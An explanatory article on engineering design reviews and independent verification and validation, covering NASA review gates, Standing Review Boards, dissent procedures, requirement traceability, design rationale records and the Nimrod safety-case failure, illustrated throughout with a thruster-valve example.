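# Engineering design review and independent verification and validation

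## What design reviews and independent verification are for

A design review is a structured examination of an engineering design at a set point in a project. The reviewers decide whether the project may proceed, or advise those who do. In independent verification and validation (IV&V), a team separate from the developers checks the work throughout the project. Both are routine in aerospace, nuclear and defense work, where products can cost billions, can kill people when they fail, and often cannot be repaired once in use.

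A single valve can show what design reviews and independent verification are for. Suppose a spacecraft steers with small rocket engines called thrusters, and each thruster has a valve that must cut off its fuel within 50 milliseconds of a command. If a valve closes late, its thruster fires for too long and the spacecraft ends up pointing the wrong way.

### How a large project runs

The 50-millisecond limit is a requirement, a statement of something the product must do. NASA's systems engineering rules (2023) define an acceptable requirement as clear, feasible, unambiguous and possible to check. "The valve shall close quickly" would not be acceptable, because nobody could say whether a given valve had met it.

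NASA's systems engineering handbook divides a spaceflight project into seven phases. Teams first study many possible missions, then choose a concept and settle the main requirements. In the third phase, Phase B, they produce a preliminary design and finish developing any new technology it needs. Phase C covers detailed design and the manufacture of parts, and Phase D covers assembly, testing and launch. The last two phases are operation and closeout. For the valve, engineers decide in the early phases how steadily the spacecraft must point. In Phase B they use that requirement to set a closing time and choose a type of valve. In Phase C they produce the drawings and the valve itself, which technicians test alone and then, in Phase D, as part of the whole spacecraft.

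Along the way, the project approves versions of the requirements and the design. Each approved version is called a baseline, and the project can change it only by a formal procedure. Once the 50-millisecond figure is in the baseline, the engineer in charge of the valve can't relax it to 80 without proposing the change and giving the people who work on pointing and on the control software a chance to object.

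A gate is a decision point between project phases, which NASA calls a "key decision point". Before a project can pass a gate, reviewers examine the design and report on it. A separate official, who has the authority to stop the project, then makes the decision. That official may let the project through with conditions to clear by an agreed date, send it back to fix its deficiencies and try again, or end it.

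At the preliminary design review (PDR), held at the end of Phase B, reviewers assess whether the chosen approach can meet the requirements within limits on cost, schedule and risk. At the critical design review (CDR), in Phase C, they assess whether the detailed design is complete enough to build. Under NASA's rules, each review has entrance criteria, which state what must be ready before it may begin, even if its scheduled date has arrived, and success criteria, which state what the project must show to pass. Also at the end of Phase B, NASA commits to a cost and schedule for the project. For projects with a lifetime cost above $250 million, it makes that commitment to Congress and the White House budget office.

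Projects put so much effort into documents because documents are usually cheap to change. If someone notices at PDR that 50 milliseconds is too slow, the project edits a number and picks a faster valve. After manufacture, the same discovery means buying new valves, perhaps redesigning the circuits that drive them, and repeating the tests. After launch, the problem may be impossible to fix. NASA's *Fundamentals of Systems Engineering* illustrates this with curves from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's procurement staff. In the example, a project spends only about 15% of its lifetime cost during design, but design decisions commit about 75% of it because they determine how much the product will cost to test, make, operate and maintain. The figures show a general pattern and don't measure what late corrections cost.

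### Verification and validation

Two different things can be wrong with the valve. One is that it takes 80 milliseconds on the test bench when the requirement is 50. It then fails verification, the check that a product meets its stated requirements. Engineers verify by test, analysis, demonstration or inspection, and here timing the valve is enough.

In the other case, the valve closes in 45 milliseconds and passes every test, yet the spacecraft still swings off target after each burn. Whoever wrote the requirement copied the closing time from a heavier spacecraft, but this one carries a telescope that needs the fuel cut within 20 milliseconds. This is a failure of validation, which means checking that a product does what its users need in its real setting. Easterbrook (2012), in *Verification and Validation*, a lecture for computer science students in Toronto, phrases verification as the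 question "Are we building the system right?" and validation as "Are we building the right system?"

The second failure is harder to see because the paperwork is all consistent. A test against a requirement cannot expose an error in the requirement. NASA therefore defines validation both for the finished product and, continuously, for the requirements themselves. The requirements must be complete and consistent, and each must trace back to a higher-level requirement or goal. An engineer who traced the 50 milliseconds back to the telescope's pointing goal and redid the calculation would have found the mistake before anyone bought a valve.

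### Four activities that people confuse

Several groups check a design during a project, and to an outsider their work can look like the same check done four times.

| Activity | Who does it | When | Question about the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own testing | The engineers who design and build it | As they work | Does it close within 50 milliseconds on the bench? |
| Quality assurance | A group that monitors standards and procedures | At audits and inspections during the work | Did the test follow the approved procedure, with a calibrated timer? |
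| Design review | A board of reviewers | At set points, such as PDR and CDR | Is this design ready for the next phase? |
| IV&V | A team separate from the developers | Throughout the project | Is 50 milliseconds the right limit, and do the valve and its software really meet it? |

*Software Verification and Validation* (Wallace and Fujii, 1989), a report for the US standards institute NIST, makes these distinctions for software, the field where IV&V developed. It describes quality assurance as mainly a check that the process and its products conform to established standards. If the technicians followed the procedure and signed the record, the audit passes, even if 50 milliseconds was the wrong number for the valve.

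A design review has several broader purposes, according to NASA: to weigh the tradeoffs behind the design, to look for weak or marginal points, to judge whether the work is ready for the next stage, and to leave a record of decisions that people can consult later. The review is still an event, and the project team prepares the technical material for it. Easterbrook classes PDR and CDR as management reviews, meant to give managers and sponsors confidence that the design is sound. Engineers may also call walkthroughs and formal inspections reviews. Developers hold walkthroughs, usually informally, to understand the design choices in a piece of work and find defects. Formal inspections also collect data on the defects, so that an organization can see where its process goes wrong.

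Unlike all of them, IV&V is continuous. Wallace and Fujii stress that it gives managers a view of the work at all times and "not just at major review milestones", which may be far apart. In the fully independent arrangement they describe, the team does not use results from the developers' quality assurance or systems engineering groups. It rederives algorithms from basic principles, computes timing to see whether the software can respond fast enough, usually runs its own tests, and sends its reports to both the customer and the developers. For the valve, the team might use the spacecraft's mass and the thruster's force to work out how soon the fuel must stop, and then measure how long the software takes to issue the command. The team also brings its findings to the design reviews, where it gives its own technical evaluation.

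Verification and validation need not be independent. A project can place the people who do this work inside the developers' engineering group, inside quality assurance or with the eventual users. Wallace and Fujii see low cost as the main advantage of the first two arrangements. In their view, however, a project loses objectivity if it uses the engineering group, and loses independent analysis and testing if it uses quality assurance.

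### Where staged reviews came from

Officials examined designs before the missile age. Johnson (2002) recounts in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation, 1945–1965* that military engineers at Wright Field in Ohio reviewed and approved aircraft specifications, designs, hardware and tests at every phase of development. They could leave some planning loose because a prototype flew before the service ordered large numbers, and designers fixed the problems that test pilots reported.

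Ballistic missiles broke that pattern in the 1950s. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force program, was racing the Soviet Union and had all the elements designed at the same time. A flaw in one component could then spread to factory tooling, ground equipment, crew training and missiles already built. Engineers also could not bring a missile back from a test flight for repair. In the first series of Atlas tests, three flights succeeded and five failed. By 1960 the Air Force was telling Congress that its missiles were nearly 80% reliable, while one of Schriever's deputies put the true figure at 56%.

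Engineers traced a number of the failures to mismatches between the drawings and the missile on the launch pad. In the rush to fix problems, people had modified the hardware without recording the changes. To prevent this, the Air Force established configuration control on its Minuteman missile in 1959, drawing on Boeing's practice. A board with members from every organization involved had to approve each change, and paperwork linked specifications to designs and designs to hardware. If a power engineer wanted to raise a voltage from 5 to 7 volts, everyone whose equipment used that power would hear of it. Managers soon required a cost and schedule estimate with each proposal, so they could also use the board to control spending.

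The Defense Department then introduced checkpoints for spending. In 1961 John Rubel, a research official under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, proposed that the secretary approve a project only after contractors had completed a preliminary design and a cost estimate based on it. Until then, awarding a preliminary design contract had in practice meant approving development and production too. Some officers disliked the change. Colonel Jewell Maxwell cited an estimate that it would add six to nine months to one missile program, and warned against insisting on final answers at the stage "when data are most meager and decisions are most subjective". Colonel Otto Glasser feared that a proposal that survived so many boards and committees would contain only technology that none of them objected to.

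Samuel Phillips, an Air Force officer who had managed Minuteman, brought the methods to the Moon program. NASA (2013) credits him with introducing configuration control to Apollo. In August 1965, Phillips and George Mueller, the head of NASA's human spaceflight office, set out six checkpoints, from a preliminary design review to a flight readiness review before each launch. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the lunar spacecraft, describes a three-week critical design review that November of the command module, the cabin in which the crew traveled. Alan Kehlet, the contractor's project manager, said the presenters would show what the specification called for in each system and then show the design. He also explained why one test vehicle was about four weeks behind. He said that a system had not been defined, which delayed the schematics and therefore decisions about where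 the wires should run, and that NASA shared the blame.

Independent verification of software has a separate origin. Wallace and Fujii trace it to the loss of a Mariner space probe on an Atlas rocket, after a programmer's misuse of a hyphen caused the guidance software to steer by the wrong radar data. They date the loss to 1961, though Mariner 1 failed in July 1962. In response, the Air Force required independent review of the guidance equations and software for all its mission-critical launches.

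Written standards then made the sequence of reviews routine. The Air Force's Electronic Systems Division issued a guide to formal reviews to be held jointly by the buyer and the contractor, and updated it to reflect a Pentagon policy memo of May 1970. The military standard MIL-STD-1521 also covered these reviews. Its revision B, *Technical Reviews and Audits for Systems, Equipments, and Computer Software* (1985), went from a system requirements review through PDR and CDR to a formal qualification review. The US Air Force canceled it in April 1995, moving two audits into another standard and leaving the rest without a replacement. The current standard for US defense projects, from a professional society of engineers (IEEE, 2015), defines the purpose and criteria of each review.

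This history does not prove that reviews work. Missiles became more reliable after configuration control was introduced, but the Air Force was also testing components harder and moving to solid fuel, which eliminated many of the parts that leaked or jammed. Other evidence is needed to determine whether reviews catch serious flaws and how much time and money they take. It is also needed to determine how independent the reviewers must be, since a team that takes the 50-millisecond figure from the developers' own analysis will repeat the developers' mistake. The last question is which parts of the practice apply to plans that AI systems write, when someone must approve a plan before any person or machine carries it out.

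## How a project passes from one review to the next

A NASA project goes through a series of reviews between its first requirements and launch. An appendix to NASA's systems engineering rules, NPR 7123.1D, lists the entrance and success criteria for these reviews in 21 tables. This edition took effect in July 2023 and runs until July 2028.

The table shows the main reviews in order. The lettered points in the last column are NASA's key decision points.

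| Review | What the project brings | What the reviewers ask | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| System requirements review | Proposed requirements, traced to the mission's goals | Are the requirements complete, and can engineers check each one? | The project settles its mission concept; at point B an official decides whether preliminary design may start |
| Preliminary design review (PDR) | Preliminary design, plans for assembly and testing, cost and schedule estimates | Can this design meet the requirements within limits on cost, schedule and risk? | At point C an official decides whether to commit to a cost and launch date |
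| Critical design review (CDR) | Detailed drawings, analyses, test plans | Is the design complete enough to build? | Manufacture goes ahead |
| System integration review | Parts, their test records, assembly procedures | Are the parts, facilities and staff ready for assembly? | At point D an official decides whether to start assembling and testing the whole system |
| Test readiness review | A test procedure, the item to test, instruments | Will the test give valid results without damaging the item? | The project runs the test or postpones it |
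| Operational and flight readiness reviews | Test results, remaining problems, trained operators | Are the spacecraft and its operators ready? | At point E an official decides on launch and operation |

No key decision point comes directly after CDR. Point C comes before the detailed design exists, and point D comes after technicians have made most of the parts. Between the two points, a project that does poorly at CDR stops only if its managers, or the officials who receive the results, decide to stop it.

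### What a project must show at PDR and CDR

Some of the criteria are documents that must be approved. In the 2023 edition, NASA added a requirement for "Verification and Validation plans to be baselined at PDR", and a similar one for the plan for assembling the parts. The previous edition required the results of verification and validation but set no date for approving the plan. A team with a 50-millisecond thruster valve must now decide by PDR how it will time the valve, for instance on a bench at room temperature or in a cold vacuum chamber. If the team waited until the valve arrived, it might not have a chamber booked.

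Other criteria call for judgment. At PDR, the project must show that its design is likely to meet the requirements with acceptable risk and adequate margins, which are the gaps between what the requirements allow and what engineers predict. At CDR, the design must be "sufficiently mature to proceed to full-scale fabrication, assembly, integration, and testing", as the NASA Office of Inspector General wrote in *NASA’s Standing Review Board Practices* (2025), its audit of the boards that conduct these reviews.

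"Adequate" and "sufficiently mature" have no numerical definition, though for CDR, Congress's auditors use a threshold of 90% of drawings released. NASA also expects projects to adapt the rules to their size, complexity and acceptable risk, and to record their changes. A small research satellite may therefore have to meet fewer criteria than a crewed spacecraft.

### The Standing Review Board

For the most important reviews, including PDR and CDR, NASA uses a Standing Review Board, typically 12 to 16 people from outside the project. The chair is usually a recognized expert in the field. The other members cover technical subjects such as propulsion and electronics, as well as cost and schedule. They may be NASA employees who work on something else, or come from other agencies, companies and universities. The core membership is meant to stay the same until the project passes its operational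 readiness review, so that the people who raised a problem at PDR are still there at CDR.

A group of senior officials, the Convening Authorities, chooses the review board's chair and approves its members. The group includes NASA's chief engineer, its chief financial officer, the director of the NASA center involved, the head of the mission directorate (the headquarters division responsible for the project), and the official who will decide at the next key decision point. Nobody with a conflict of interest serious enough to impair their judgment may serve on a board, although NASA can waive this rule for someone with rare expertise.

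The board assesses how the project serves NASA's goals, its management, its technical approach, its cost and schedule estimates with the funding behind them, its other resources (such as staff and facilities), and its handling of risk. It first gets access to cost and schedule data 100 days before a review and receives formal deliveries at 60 and 20 days. The chair and the project's leaders discuss 30 to 90 days ahead whether everything will be ready, and the review should go ahead on schedule only if it will be. After the review, each member writes a report with scores. The chair sends officials a summary within 24 to 48 hours, and the board later briefs them in full.

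According to NASA's *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023), members of a standing review board do not "impose requirements on, make decisions for, or direct the program or project". A single official decides at each key decision point, and can let a project proceed even if the board recommends that it wait. For projects in NASA's top category, that official is the associate administrator, the agency's third-ranking official, who may delegate the decision. For the rest, it is the head of the mission directorate. NASA assigns the categories by cost, priority and factors such as a human crew or radioactive material.

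### From a finding to its closure

A board member who sees a problem writes a request for action, which the project must answer. Some requests are minor, such as one about an out-of-date risk management plan at a requirements review for a NASA electric aircraft project. A technical request can take months to settle, as an invented case illustrates.

At PDR, the project's engineers predict that the thruster valve will close in 46 milliseconds. The limit is 50, so the margin is 4 milliseconds, or 8%. Under the project's design standard, the margin at this stage should be at least 20%, which means a predicted closing time of 40 milliseconds or less. The standard is this strict because predictions for unbuilt parts tend to be optimistic. A propulsion specialist on the board also notices that the prediction is for a new valve at room temperature. In space the seals will be cold and stiff, and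 the spring will weaken with use.

In the request, the specialist describes the problem and specifies the evidence that would settle it, which is a test showing that a prototype valve closes in 40 milliseconds or less when cold and after several thousand openings. A request to "look again at the valve margin" would leave the two sides arguing about whether the project had done so. The project numbers the request, makes the valve engineer responsible for it and sets a deadline two months before CDR. The board mentions the request in its briefing, and the official at point C lets the project continue on condition that it meets the deadline.

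In the test, the cold, worn valve takes 53 milliseconds, so the design would have violated the requirement in flight, even though the predicted time met it. A stiffer spring cuts the time to 38 milliseconds, a margin of 24%, but the valve now needs more current to open than its circuit can supply. Both the valve and the circuit are in the baseline, so the engineer proposes a formal change, and the electronics team agrees to redesign the circuit.

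The engineer's answer to the request contains the test report, the approved change and the new drawings. The specialist checks that the valve in the drawings is the one that passed the test, and accepts the answer. At CDR the board looks at the same evidence and the project closes the request. Technicians will still have to time the valves that fly, because a valve can be badly made even when its design is good.

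### How an engineer can appeal

Suppose instead that the project manager had decided 8% was enough, and the valve engineer thought this was dangerous. NASA's procedure for such a case is a Formal Dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends. They take this to the next level of management, and an engineer who is still not satisfied can appeal upward as far as the NASA administrator. NASA's board handbook explains that when the agency replaced the term "dissenting opinion" with "Formal Dissent", it kept the existing process and added a faster route to senior officials.

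The appeal can go outside the project manager's chain of command, because NASA has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health whose line of command is separate from that of the projects. In its systems engineering rules, NASA makes the engineering authority responsible for ensuring that projects consider risks and follow good practice. It also observes that poor communication contributed to most of the agency's major failures. It says that people at all levels should be able to raise concerns "without fear of adverse consequences", though an appeal still requires someone willing to disagree with their manager on the record.

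### Where the procedure fails

A review can go ahead because it is scheduled, even if the project is not ready. When the NASA Office of Inspector General examined 72 reviews in 30 programs and projects, it found that 22 had no readiness assessment in the recommended 30 to 90 days beforehand. For 53 of the 72, the records were too poor to tell whether the board had received its data on time. In the auditors' survey of people involved in the boards, 59 of 125 said that missing or late information had harmed the quality of a review. Some reviewers worked through weekends and holidays to catch up, and some assessments were rushed or incomplete. If the valve's cold test results arrived two days before CDR, the specialist could read the conclusion but would have little time to check how the technicians had measured the closing time.

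A project can also pass with important work unfinished. OSAM-1 was a NASA mission to refuel a satellite in orbit. In February 2022 its review board concluded that it had met all the success criteria for critical design review (CDR), but noted that the schedule was aggressive and that some subsystems had not reached CDR level. Two months later, NASA raised the project's approved cost from $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion and moved the latest launch date from September 2025 to December 2026. A separate review board then recommended ending the mission, and NASA did so in February 2024. The auditors think the CDR board may have put too little emphasis on cost and schedule risk. The mission also had other problems. The contractor was not making a profit on its fixed-price contract, which gave it little incentive to perform better, and the space industry had moved beyond what the mission set out to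 demonstrate.

Passing a project with conditions can be sensible. If only the valve's cold test remains, there is little reason to delay the antenna drawings. But the project may then spend money on the assumption that the test will go well. If the circuit boards are already in production when the valve turns out to need more current, the project will pay almost as much to fix the problem as it would have without a review.

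The third weakness is that a project can close a request for action without the reviewer's agreement. One board member told the auditors about requests where "the project thought they were on top of it but weren't", with serious effects on cost and schedule. A related problem arose with Psyche, a mission to an asteroid. Its board had named schedule as the largest risk, yet late flight software made the spacecraft miss its 2022 launch. It launched 14 months later than planned and will arrive more than three years late. The panel that investigated the delay urged NASA to track technical requests until the board was satisfied with the answers. In the valve example, this would prevent the project from closing the request by promising to choose a better spring later.

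Some reviewers also report pressure to soften what they write. In the auditors' survey, 5 of 23 chairs said they had felt pressure to change scores or recommendations, most often to make the wording less forceful or alter a score. Of the 111 members, 7 said their own chair had pressed them to change a score or to close, withdraw or hold back a request. These numbers are small, depend on what people remembered and were willing to report, and don't show how often anyone gave way.

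Many people on the boards think more contact with projects would help. Of 134 respondents, 114 wanted additional meetings between the formal reviews, which can be more than a year apart. In a separate questionnaire for senior managers, four of the six who answered the question disagreed. Other participants worried that extra meetings would burden the projects, and that reviewers who spent too much time with a project might lose their independence.

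### Who controls the boards

Until 2015, a central NASA office ran the review boards with its own staff. NASA then closed the office and gave the work to the mission directorates to make managers more accountable for their projects. The NASA Office of Inspector General sees a potential conflict of interest, because a directorate now helps choose the people who judge its projects. A small headquarters office maintains the board handbook but cannot enforce it.

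The auditors made 12 recommendations in July 2025. NASA accepted 11 in full and the most important one only in part. It promised a revised handbook by March 2026 and training for new board members by July 2026. On the partly accepted recommendation, NASA agreed that board members need someone independent to turn to and said the headquarters office already offered this, but it did not agree to give that office more power over the boards.

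The management rules that require the boards, NPR 7120.5F, were also close to expiring. NASA (2024) reissued them as an interim directive that ran from December 2024 to December 2025, and its index of directives lists the original's expiry date as August 3, 2026.

In May 2026, *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman* (Isaacman, 2026) announced a larger change. The mission directorates would report directly to the administrator, and the associate administrator would also become chief engineer. Isaacman argues that an associate administrator who no longer stands between the administrator and the directorates can give more objective advice. Under the arrangement the auditors described in 2025, however, the associate administrator decides whether the largest projects may proceed, and the chief engineer is a separate member of the group that appoints those projects' boards. Unless NASA reassigns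 one of these duties, the same person now helps appoint the boards and decides whether the projects proceed.

Isaacman also ordered recommendations within 60 days on how to strengthen the technical authorities while preserving their independence, including how a technical judgment should reach decision-makers or be appealed. The result matters to the valve engineer because a dissent that rises through the engineering line now reaches an official near the top who may also have approved the project.

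### Defense reviews run by the program manager

The US Defense Department uses much the same sequence. Under its Instruction 5000.88, *Engineering of Defense Systems*, issued in 2020, a program reviews its requirements or functions, then holds a PDR and a CDR. The main difference is that the program manager conducts the reviews. For the largest programs, the Pentagon's research and engineering office sends its own assessment of the PDR and CDR to the official who decides whether the program may enter its next phase. The Pentagon's 2025 acquisition reforms put more weight on speed.

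A military program manager is usually independent of the company that designs the product and has a strong interest in finding its mistakes before paying for them. The manager controls the contract and can order a correction, whereas a NASA board can only recommend one. But the manager is also responsible for the program's cost and schedule. The manager who judges whether 46 milliseconds is good enough for the valve will have to explain the delay if it needs a new spring and a new circuit. On the largest programs, an outside assessment reduces this conflict of interest, provided the assessors see the test data as well as the manager's summary. On smaller programs, independence depends more on which experts the manager invites and whether they can take a disagreement to someone else.

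## The records a reviewer needs: traced requirements and reasons for design choices

At the critical design review (CDR), a board member sees from the drawings that each thruster has only one valve. If a valve sticks open, its thruster will keep firing until the fuel runs out. The designers may have considered a second valve and rejected it to save mass, or they may never have thought about a valve sticking open. The drawings would look the same in either case, so a reviewer who has only the finished design must ask someone who remembers, repeat the analysis, or take the design on trust.

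Two kinds of record help a reviewer. Traceability records link each requirement to the design elements that meet it and the tests that check it, and link those elements and tests back to the requirement. Design rationale records explain why the designers made a choice and which options they rejected.

### Reading a trace table

Engineers usually keep trace links in a table. Part of the one for the thrusters might look like this:

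| Requirement | Design element | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Each valve closes within 50 milliseconds of a command | Closing spring and valve circuit | Timing test on a cold, worn valve |
| A valve closes by itself if it loses power | Closing spring | None |
| The software reports any valve that fails to close | Position sensor and reporting software | Simulated stuck valve |
| None | Software timer that closes any valve after 30 seconds | Timer test |

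The requirement in the second row has no test. The spring probably closes the valve when the power fails, but nobody plans to cut the power to check. The engineers may have forgotten the test, or they may mean to rely on a calculation, which the table should then cite. The table shows the reviewer to ask for one or the other.

The timer in the last row works and passes its test, but no requirement calls for it. Perhaps a programmer copied it from an earlier spacecraft that never fired its thrusters for more than 30 seconds. If this mission needs a 45-second burn to enter orbit, the timer will end the burn early. Or perhaps the programmer added it to stop a thruster if the software fails to send a closing command. In that case, the requirement is missing, and the people who plan the burns need to know about the limit. NASA's *SWE-052*, a handbook page on traceability, calls elements like this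 "orphans". It advises the project team and its assurance staff to discuss whether each one is necessary and, if so, to add the missing requirement.

A full row is weaker evidence than an empty cell, because it shows only that someone has connected a test to a requirement, and the test could still be a poor one. The first row would look just as complete if the technicians had timed a new valve at room temperature.

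### What aviation and NASA rules require

Developers who follow DO-178C (2011), the main standard for software on civil aircraft, trace requirements in both directions, down to the source code and across to test cases, procedures and results. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the US regulator's own engineers, says they already checked links both ways under the 1992 edition. The new edition made the trace data a separate item that developers must produce. The demands are lighter for software whose failure would be less serious.

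Developers also check for orphans by running the tests they wrote from the requirements and recording which parts of the program those tests exercise. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose. This check would reveal the thruster timer, because no test written from a requirement would exercise it.

DO-178C also has a rule for "derived" requirements, which designers add beyond what the higher-level requirements specify. Developers should explain each one and send it to the engineers responsible for the whole system and its safety assessment. If the programmer had added the timer deliberately, someone who knew about the 45-second burn would have been told about it under this rule.

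NASA (2022) has similar rules in NPR 7150.2D, which runs until March 2027. For more critical classes of software, project managers must link software requirements to higher-level requirements, hazards, design components, verification and recorded defects, and must link the design components to the code. For basic research software, only the links to hazards, verification and defects are required. In the case of the single valve, a reviewer could use the hazard links to look up "valve sticks open" and see which software requirements, if any, deal with it. If the hazard isn't listed, the designers have probably overlooked it.

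### Evidence that trace links help

Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed ran a controlled experiment on whether trace links help people change software they did not write. According to Mäder's *The Benefits of Traceability During Software Implementation* (2015), 71 people worked on real maintenance tasks, half of them with links and half without. *Requirements Traceability When Maintaining Software*, an article by Antony for a company that sells traceability tools, reports that the participants solved 461 tasks, such as fixing reported bugs, in a project scheduling program and a medical records program. With links they took an average of 678 seconds per task, 24% less than the 889 seconds they took without, and they got 74% of the tasks right instead of 50%. Mäder and Egyed's earlier report on 52 participants, *Assessing the Effect of Requirements Traceability for Software Maintenance* (2012),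 found a similar pattern: people with links worked 21% faster and produced 60% more correct solutions.

Because the experiment compared work with and without links, it is good evidence that links help newcomers find the right part of an unfamiliar program. But the participants sketched their solutions on paper, and each task took only about 15 minutes. They also knew that something needed changing, whereas a design reviewer must notice a problem that nobody has reported. The time saved on each task also doesn't account for the work of creating the links and keeping them up to date.

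*Traceability and SysML Design Slices to Support Safety Inspections* (Briand, Falessi and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that is closer to a reviewer's work. The researchers planted faults in a design and asked inspectors whether it met its safety requirements. All the inspectors received the whole design, and one group also received extracts, made from the trace links, that contained only the parts relevant to each requirement. The inspectors with extracts made more correct decisions, were more certain of them and needed less effort. The extracts depended on accurate links, however, so a missing link to a relevant part could have misled the inspectors.

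Patrick Rempel and Mäder looked for the effect in real projects by comparing how complete the trace links were for each component of medium to large open-source programs with the number of defects in that component. Their full 2017 study covered 24 projects and found lower defect rates where the links were more complete. Mäder treats this as evidence that traceability improves quality. The study has the advantage of covering years of ordinary development, but nobody assigned the links at random. A team that keeps careful links may also test more carefully, and a simple component is easier to trace and to get right. The result therefore can't show how many defects a project would avoid by adding links and changing nothing else.

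### Missing links and language models

Even where regulators ask for trace links, companies often supply poor ones. Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, describes an analysis of documents that medical device makers sent to the US Food and Drug Administration. All the makers had tried to follow the agency's guidance, but the researchers found serious deficiencies in almost every submission, including missing links and duplicates. Rempel blames a habit of adding links as an afterthought, when they are hard to repair. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) examines a telecommunications company where links were generally lacking and researchers could not reconstruct them in most cases.

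Researchers have long tried to automate the repair. According to *ReqToCode* (2026), early programs matched the words in requirements and code, and later ones used neural networks to find similar meanings in different words. These networks often need many examples of correct links, which few projects have, and they may not work on new material. In *Classifier or Prompt* (2025), a classifier that traced requirements to legal provisions beat older methods but gave unsatisfactory results on documents it had not seen. The researchers therefore tried using GPT-4o, a general language model, to trace the requirements in four documents to European privacy law.

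A language model can work from a few examples in its instructions. *TraceLLM* (2026) studies how to choose those examples, because the choice can affect the quality of the links. *R2Code* (2026) adds a step in which the system checks its proposed links for consistency.

Such a tool can be judged by its precision, the share of its proposed links that are correct, and its recall, the share of all correct links that it finds. If a project has 100 correct links and a model proposes 80, of which 72 are right, its precision is 90% and its recall is 72%. The 28 missing links take up the reviewer's time, because each looks like a gap that needs explaining. The eight false links can do more harm, because a false link may make an untested requirement look tested.

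Some tests score the links a model proposes but not the ones it misses. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026), researchers asked leading models to connect the goals of the Rust programming language project with related online discussions. Human assessors checked the proposed links, and the researchers scored how many of the top suggestions were right and whether the best ones came first. These scores show how useful a list of suggestions is, but a reviewer can't use them to tell whether an empty cell is a real gap.

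*ReqToCode* raises the more basic objection that every recovery method works after the fact, and it proposes building the links into the code as developers write it. A model recovering links afterward might connect the thruster timer to the 50-millisecond requirement because both concern closing a valve. The table would then look complete, and the reviewer would lose the clue that nobody had asked for the timer.

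### Recording the reasons

Even a correct link leaves out the reason for it. One participant in Mäder and Egyed's experiment found some links confusing and wanted comments on them. In 1970, the design theorist Horst Rittel and Werner Kunz proposed a way to record reasons, which they called an issue-based information system. Designers write down each open question as an "issue", list the possible answers as "positions", and attach the arguments for and against each position.

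For the thrusters, the issue might be what stops the fuel if a valve sticks open:

| Position | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Put a second valve on each thruster | Either valve can stop the fuel | More mass, and the thruster is lost if either valve fails to open |
| Put one shared valve upstream | Adds only one valve | Closing it shuts down every thruster on that line |
| Keep a single valve | The valve never stuck open in 40,000 test openings | Dirt in the fuel could hold it open |

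If the designers kept the single valve and recorded this table, the board member would know they had chosen it deliberately. The reviewer could also test the reasoning, for instance by asking whether the fuel in those 40,000 openings was as dirty as the fuel in a real tank.

Later methods made such records easier to use. In the 1980s Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman built gIBIS, a program that displayed issues, positions and arguments as a linked map. In 1991 Allan MacLean and colleagues published a method called Questions, Options and Criteria, in which designers compare every option against the same criteria, such as mass and reliability.

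Engineers still often fail to keep these records, largely because the people who write them are not the ones who benefit. Jonathan Grudin described this problem in 1988 for software that groups share, which tends to fail when some people must do extra work for the benefit of others. The valve engineer has to write up the rejected options while trying to finish the drawings, but the people who benefit are a reviewer months later and whoever inherits the design. The record may even hurt the engineer, because it gives reviewers the best arguments against the chosen design.

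Reasons that people write down afterward can also be tidier than the real ones. In 1986 David Parnas and Paul Clements recommended that software designers "fake" a rational process by producing the documents that an orderly process would have left, because readers find them easier to use. They still advised recording rejected alternatives. A reviewer can check whether a stated reason supports the design, but this doesn't establish that it was the designer's actual reason. The same doubt applies to the reasons an AI system gives for a plan.

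The DO-178C rule on derived requirements reduces the imbalance between writer and reader. Developers have to give reasons only for requirements they introduced themselves, which limits the writing, and a certification engineer will look for those reasons. The rule would not have helped with the single valve if the designers never wrote a requirement about valves sticking open.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

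A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. For the thrusters, the main claim might be that a stuck valve will not cause the loss of the spacecraft. One supporting argument could be that valves rarely stick, with the endurance tests as evidence. Another could be that the other thrusters can hold the spacecraft steady until the fuel runs out, with a simulation as evidence. Projects at the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) use safety cases to apply for safety approvals. The MOD accepts historical records and expert judgment as evidence, as well as analysis and tests.

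A safety case can look complete when the analysis is missing, as one of the ministry's own did. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no automatic fire suppression. The ministry had finished the Nimrod's safety case the year before, after nearly four years of work. It cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books.

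The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, which appears in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the work and a ministry project team carried out the third, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent advisor. Haddon-Cave concluded that if they had worked with proper skill and care, they would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He had the benefit of hindsight, but his conclusion is plausible because the danger came from fuel close to hot pipes, which anyone examining that part of the aircraft could have seen.

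In a later speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that 40% of the risks in the Nimrod safety case had not been properly closed or reduced, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials nevertheless accepted the safety case as complete during a slide presentation. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had taken no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Human Factors 101's *A Failure of Leadership, Culture and Priorities* adds that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, so they collected documents to support that belief, even though leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had been a warning.

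Haddon-Cave found the same faults in other military safety cases. Many gave minor hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as designed, without considering how they had aged. Auditors tended to check whether the authors had followed the procedure rather than whether the argument was sound. Diagrams could make this worse. Haddon-Cave had seen charts of safety arguments that were yards long, and warned that people take false comfort from complexity. Antony raises a related concern that AI can now produce trace tables and safety cases with a complete structure and the correct terms. A polished document is therefore weaker evidence now that someone has analyzed the hazards.

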